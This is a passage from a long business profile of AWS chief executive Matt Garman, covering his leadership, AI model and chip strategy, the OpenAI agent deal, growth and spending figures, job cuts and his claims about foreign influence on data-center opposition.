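He also chose a new head of compute. In messages to staff, Garman, Dave Brown and Dave Treadwell announced that Brown would leave at the end of July 2026 for a job outside Amazon, after nearly 19 years at AWS. Treadwell, who had run the technology behind Amazon's shops, took over compute and machine-learning services on August 1. Garman described him as one of AWS's largest and most vocal customers. Treadwell knows what it is like to depend on AWS, but within about eight months Garman had lost two executives who had worked on EC2 almost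 from the start.

### The first six months

Garman began cautiously, saying there was "not a desire to massively change anything". Most of the dozen current and former employees who spoke to Del Rey in late 2024 could name few significant changes he had made. Corey Quinn, whose firm helps large customers reduce their AWS bills, thought his caution was sensible because banks, airlines and governments want stability.

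In Garman's first six months, AWS announced that it would shut down at least 30 services or close them to new customers. Garman called this "a little bit of a clean-up". Quinn said the services were neither loved nor in high demand, but that the steady run of closures made customers wonder whether AWS might next cancel something they used. That worry is reasonable for companies that have built software on AWS's components, because they may have to rewrite it if AWS withdraws one.

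The dispute over office work began in September 2024, when Jassy announced that staff would have to work in the office five days a week from January. Executives argued that this would help newer employees absorb Amazon's culture. At an AWS staff meeting in October, Garman said that if people didn't work well in that environment and didn't want to, "that's okay, there are other companies around". He added that he didn't mean it in a bad way.

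Some employees were furious and thought he was ignoring how much the rule could disrupt people's lives. One longtime manager, who did not object to the rule itself, called Garman's handling of it "so cavalier". An AWS spokesperson replied that people saw his "direct approach" as a strength, in keeping with Amazon's principle that leaders should speak candidly, but did not address the disruption to employees' lives.

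Garman also complained that hierarchy made AWS slow. Cate Ciccolone, a security consultant, had left in spring 2024 for much the same reason, saying she needed 15 approvals to proceed with anything. She had recently received a staff award at an event Garman presided over. One of Amazon's remedies was to cut the ratio of managers to other staff by 15%.

### Many companies' models, and two kinds of chip

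Garman's AI strategy resembles the way AWS has always sold computing. Customers can use Bedrock's models, which include Anthropic's and Meta's, alongside the data and programs they already keep on AWS. By December 2024 AWS had announced a marketplace of 100 models. Amazon told Eadicicco in 2026 that more than 100,000 companies were using Bedrock.

In an April 2026 interview with Stratechery, a technology newsletter, Garman said that AWS counts it as a success when a partner's product wins, as long as it is built on AWS. Google, by contrast, promotes its own models, chips and agents as a single package. Asked whether AWS had ended up neutral by accident, Garman said it was "a little bit on purpose".

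Necessity probably played a part too. Amazon did not have a leading model when he took over, and developers were having trouble with its own assistant, Amazon Q. One AWS manager told Del Rey that its answers could be "comically incorrect", and another said it had referred to code libraries that did not exist. One employee thought it improved after Amazon used newer versions of Anthropic's Claude to train it.

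Another argument for offering many models is that customers can save money. Garman told Platformer that companies were wasting money by using the best model for every task, when a cheaper one could write code that an expensive one had planned. AWS's coding tool, Kiro, makes some of these choices automatically. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Stratechery he was somewhat surprised by how much demand was for the most advanced models. If that demand lasts, access to the few best models will matter more to AWS than offering a hundred models.

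AWS follows a similar policy with chips. It rents out Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual hardware for AI, and Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium. Trainium runs finished models as well as training new ones, despite its name, and Garman jokingly took responsibility for the "bad naming". He said most customers never deal with the chip. They send a request to a model, and the company running the model chooses the hardware. AWS can therefore move work from Nvidia's chips to its own without asking customers to rewrite anything.

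At re:Invent in December 2026, Garman said AWS would add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years to its existing Nvidia fleet, which he called the world's largest. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that he expected servers with Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, in the second half of 2027. He promised that the chip would have five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3 and twice the power efficiency. The size of the Nvidia order shows that AWS is, for now, adding Trainium to Nvidia's hardware rather than replacing it.

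AWS still sells mostly components, but under Garman it has moved somewhat further into finished applications, including office software, where it competes with Microsoft. In April 2026 it introduced Quick, a desktop assistant for office workers, and three applications for hiring, healthcare and supply chains. Garman said that other companies would build the vast majority of successful applications but that AWS could make "a handful" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon*). He thought many of them could earn higher margins than infrastructure.

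### The OpenAI agreement

For years the most obvious gap in Bedrock was OpenAI's GPT models, which the company's contract with Microsoft kept off rival clouds. In his December 2024 interview in CMSWire's *AWS CEO Matt Garman*, Garman was already willing to work with OpenAI. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract so that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. The next day AWS announced that its customers would get the latest GPT models and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

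AWS and OpenAI also announced Bedrock Managed Agents, which they had built together. Besides a model, an AI agent needs software, often called a harness, that gives it tools, records what it has done, and controls what it can access. AWS already sold these parts separately under the name AgentCore, and customers had to assemble them. The new service combines them with OpenAI's models. The agent has its own identity and permissions, and runs inside the customer's private section of AWS, where the customer's data stays. If something breaks, the customer contacts AWS, which brings in OpenAI when necessary.

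Altman said OpenAI was offering this service exclusively with Amazon. Garman would not say whether AWS would build an equivalent for other companies' models, remarking only that "the fullness of time is a long time". Customers can still use AgentCore with other models, so the agreement does not end his policy of offering a choice. However, it gives OpenAI's models a more convenient package than their competitors have.

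Garman told Oreskovic that the deal included a share of revenue but did not disclose the terms. Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI earlier in the year, and Platformer put AWS's computing contracts with OpenAI at up to $100 billion. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Some of AWS's sales therefore come from companies that Amazon helps finance, which makes those sales weaker evidence of independent demand.

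### Agents as customers, and the safeguards

"Agents are customers," Garman told Furrier before re:Invent 2026, calling them "the super users of the cloud". A human analyst usually asks a database one question at a time and studies each answer before asking the next. An agent can split the same job into thousands of queries and run them at once. Garman said agents also need computing power within milliseconds. A person or company still pays the bill, so "customers" is partly a figure of speech, but AWS charges for use, and agents that work this way could use a great deal.

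Agents can also do damage quickly. Garman told Stratechery that companies liked the promise of agents but worried about a "company-ending event". In April he proposed confining agents much as AWS already confines other software. The customer limits which systems an agent can reach, routes it through a controlled gateway, and gives it a role with limited permissions. Garman argued that cautious companies would move faster if they trusted these limits. Altman was less sure that existing methods would be enough, and said no one had settled whether an agent should use its owner's account or a separate one.

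In December Garman added AWS Greenlight, a service intended to verify mathematically that agents obey specific rules. This could give much stronger assurance than testing, which covers only the cases someone tries, but someone still has to write the right rules. For example, an agent proven never to approve a refund above $500 could still approve a thousand refunds of $499.

### Growth, market share and spending

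AWS's revenue rose 20% to $128.7 billion in 2025, and its operating profit was $45.6 billion. AWS's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were up 39.3% on a year earlier, the fastest growth in nearly five years, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

AWS's rivals have grown even faster. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy's estimates for the same quarter, and the table compares them with the position just before Garman took over.

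| | First quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS sales | $25.0 billion | $46.0 billion |
| AWS growth over a year | 17% | 39% |
| AWS operating profit | $9.4 billion | $17.8 billion |
| Market growth over a year (Synergy) | 21% | 55% |
| AWS market share (Synergy) | 31% | 26% |
| Microsoft market share (Synergy) | 25% | 19% |
| Google market share (Synergy) | 11% | 16% |

AWS no longer seems to be adding more revenue than any other cloud provider, which Selipsky believed it was doing in 2024. Its quarterly sales rose by about $13 billion over the year to September 2026, compared with $15.5 billion for Google Cloud, though Google's figure includes office software.

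Gartner's estimates also show a decline in AWS's market share, from 39% in 2023 to 37.7% in 2024. Gartner and Synergy define the market differently, so Gartner's 37.7% is not comparable with Synergy's 26%. Gartner's 2024 figure covers only seven months of Garman's time in charge.

The growth has been expensive. In February 2026 Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for the year, which also covers robots and satellites. In July Jassy raised the figure to $220 billion, mainly because memory chips cost more, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026). He said Amazon still could not meet all of that year's demand. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September.

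Jassy kept to the plan in October and predicted that AWS would grow by 40% in each of the next two years, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That would take its run rate from $184 billion to about $361 billion. AWS had a $578 billion backlog of orders, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the earnings call. But Amazon's shares fell by about 7% after the results, partly because investors worried about the company's cash.

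Garman defended the spending to Platformer in June, arguing that AWS commits to different things at different times. It has to secure land and power three to five years ahead, when demand is hard to predict, but it could sell them if it did not need them. It orders servers and chips only months ahead, often after customers have committed to using them for three to five years. This lowers the risk considerably, provided those customers can pay, but AI start-ups that depend on investors' money might be unable to pay if that funding stopped.

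He also cites a show of hands at a meeting of about 150 technology leaders. In March he told Eadicicco that 90% of them either had a "solidly positive" return on AI or expected one within six months. In June he told Platformer that 90% of roughly a hundred chief information officers in a room had raised their hands to say they had returns or could see them coming in the next couple of months. He may have been describing the same meeting both times. Both figures combine actual returns with expected ones, and some people may have felt pressure to raise their hands.

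### Junior staff and the job cuts

Garman has called replacing junior employees with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard". He told Platformer that junior staff cost the least, have not learned bad habits, and are willing to learn new tools. He said Amazon was hiring 11,000 interns and new graduates in 2026.

Over the same period Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs, in October 2025 and January 2026. Garman told Eadicicco that the cuts were making daily operations faster. Amazon has said that advances in AI did not drive most of the cuts, though Jassy has written that AI will "reduce our total corporate workforce" in the coming years. The 11,000 and the 30,000 are not directly comparable, because many interns stay only for a summer and the cuts extended across Amazon, not just AWS.

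These cuts are consistent with Garman's advice about junior staff, because a company can recruit graduates while dismissing more experienced people. They are harder to reconcile with his broader optimism. Asked whether there would be enough new work for people whose tasks AI takes over, he said that whenever he had looked into it, "I see us hiring more". Rogelberg (2026) reported in June that a group of Amazon engineers had publicly criticised the company for spending heavily on AI infrastructure while cutting staff.

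Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Garman replied that if half of jobs vanished, the economy would collapse, and AI with it. This more general argument also has a gap, because Amodei's prediction concerns a much smaller group, and the economy could survive even if many young office workers had a few very bad years. Garman makes a better point when he distinguishes changing jobs from wiping them out. People who did calculations by hand learned to use spreadsheets, and he expects the same with AI.

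Amazon Connect Talent, which AWS launched in April 2026, schedules and conducts voice interviews with job applicants without a human recruiter. Garman acknowledged that it was "automating away jobs and replacing them with new things to do". He wants recruiters to spend their time finding candidates and helping them through the hiring process.

### Did developers stop coding?

In June 2024, at an internal event, Garman said it was possible that most developers would not be coding 24 months later. When Platformer asked him about this in June 2026, he answered, "Close. I think we probably didn't exactly hit it."

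He may have been too hard on himself. He added that most developers at Amazon no longer wrote and corrected lines of Java by hand, as they had two years before. His forecast was therefore about right for Amazon, at least by his account, if "coding" means typing out code, but it was wrong if the word covers the whole job of producing software, because developers still decide what to build, design the system, direct the agents and oversee releases. Garman said AI was a very long way from being able to build something like S3 on request.

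Garman told Eadicicco that small teams were finishing projects in months that would once have taken two or three years. James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, has cautioned that people sometimes overstate AI's role in software development. Amazon dropped an internal leaderboard of staff AI use after some employees ran unnecessary tasks to climb it, and Garman admitted that the company had been measuring the wrong thing.

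### Hostile states and data centers

In October 2026, Garman published a long defence of building data centers, as more than 100 local or state moratoriums on them were under consideration in the United States. He argued that the economy, national security and ordinary people would benefit. He also claimed that hostile nations were "intentionally seeding misinformation" to slow the country down (Woollacott, 2026, *AWS CEO Matt Garman says hostile nations are 'intentionally seeding misinformation'*).

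In June, OpenAI reported that suspected China-linked fake accounts had tried to sway the debate (Collins, *OpenAI says suspected fake China-linked accounts tried to sway the debate*, 2026). In August, the social network X found a suspected Chinese network of 200,000 fake accounts (Tom's Hardware, *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm*). Only about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had pushed opposition to data centers, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Is China Secretly Fueling America's Data Center Rage?* (2026).

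The evidence that such campaigns changed many minds is much weaker. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) examined a widely cited analysis by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. Most of its examples were foreign accounts and state media repeating accurate American journalism, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure the effect.

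Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reached a similar conclusion, though he accepted that activist groups with funding from a billionaire aligned with China's ruling party had helped block projects in one or two places. He also cited polls by the news site Heatmap, in which voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data center nearby, but 71% were against it in May 2026. A few hundred fake accounts are unlikely to explain a change that large. Garman was probably right that foreign governments or their supporters are trying to inflame the argument, but most of the opposition appears to come from Americans who don't want a data center near them.
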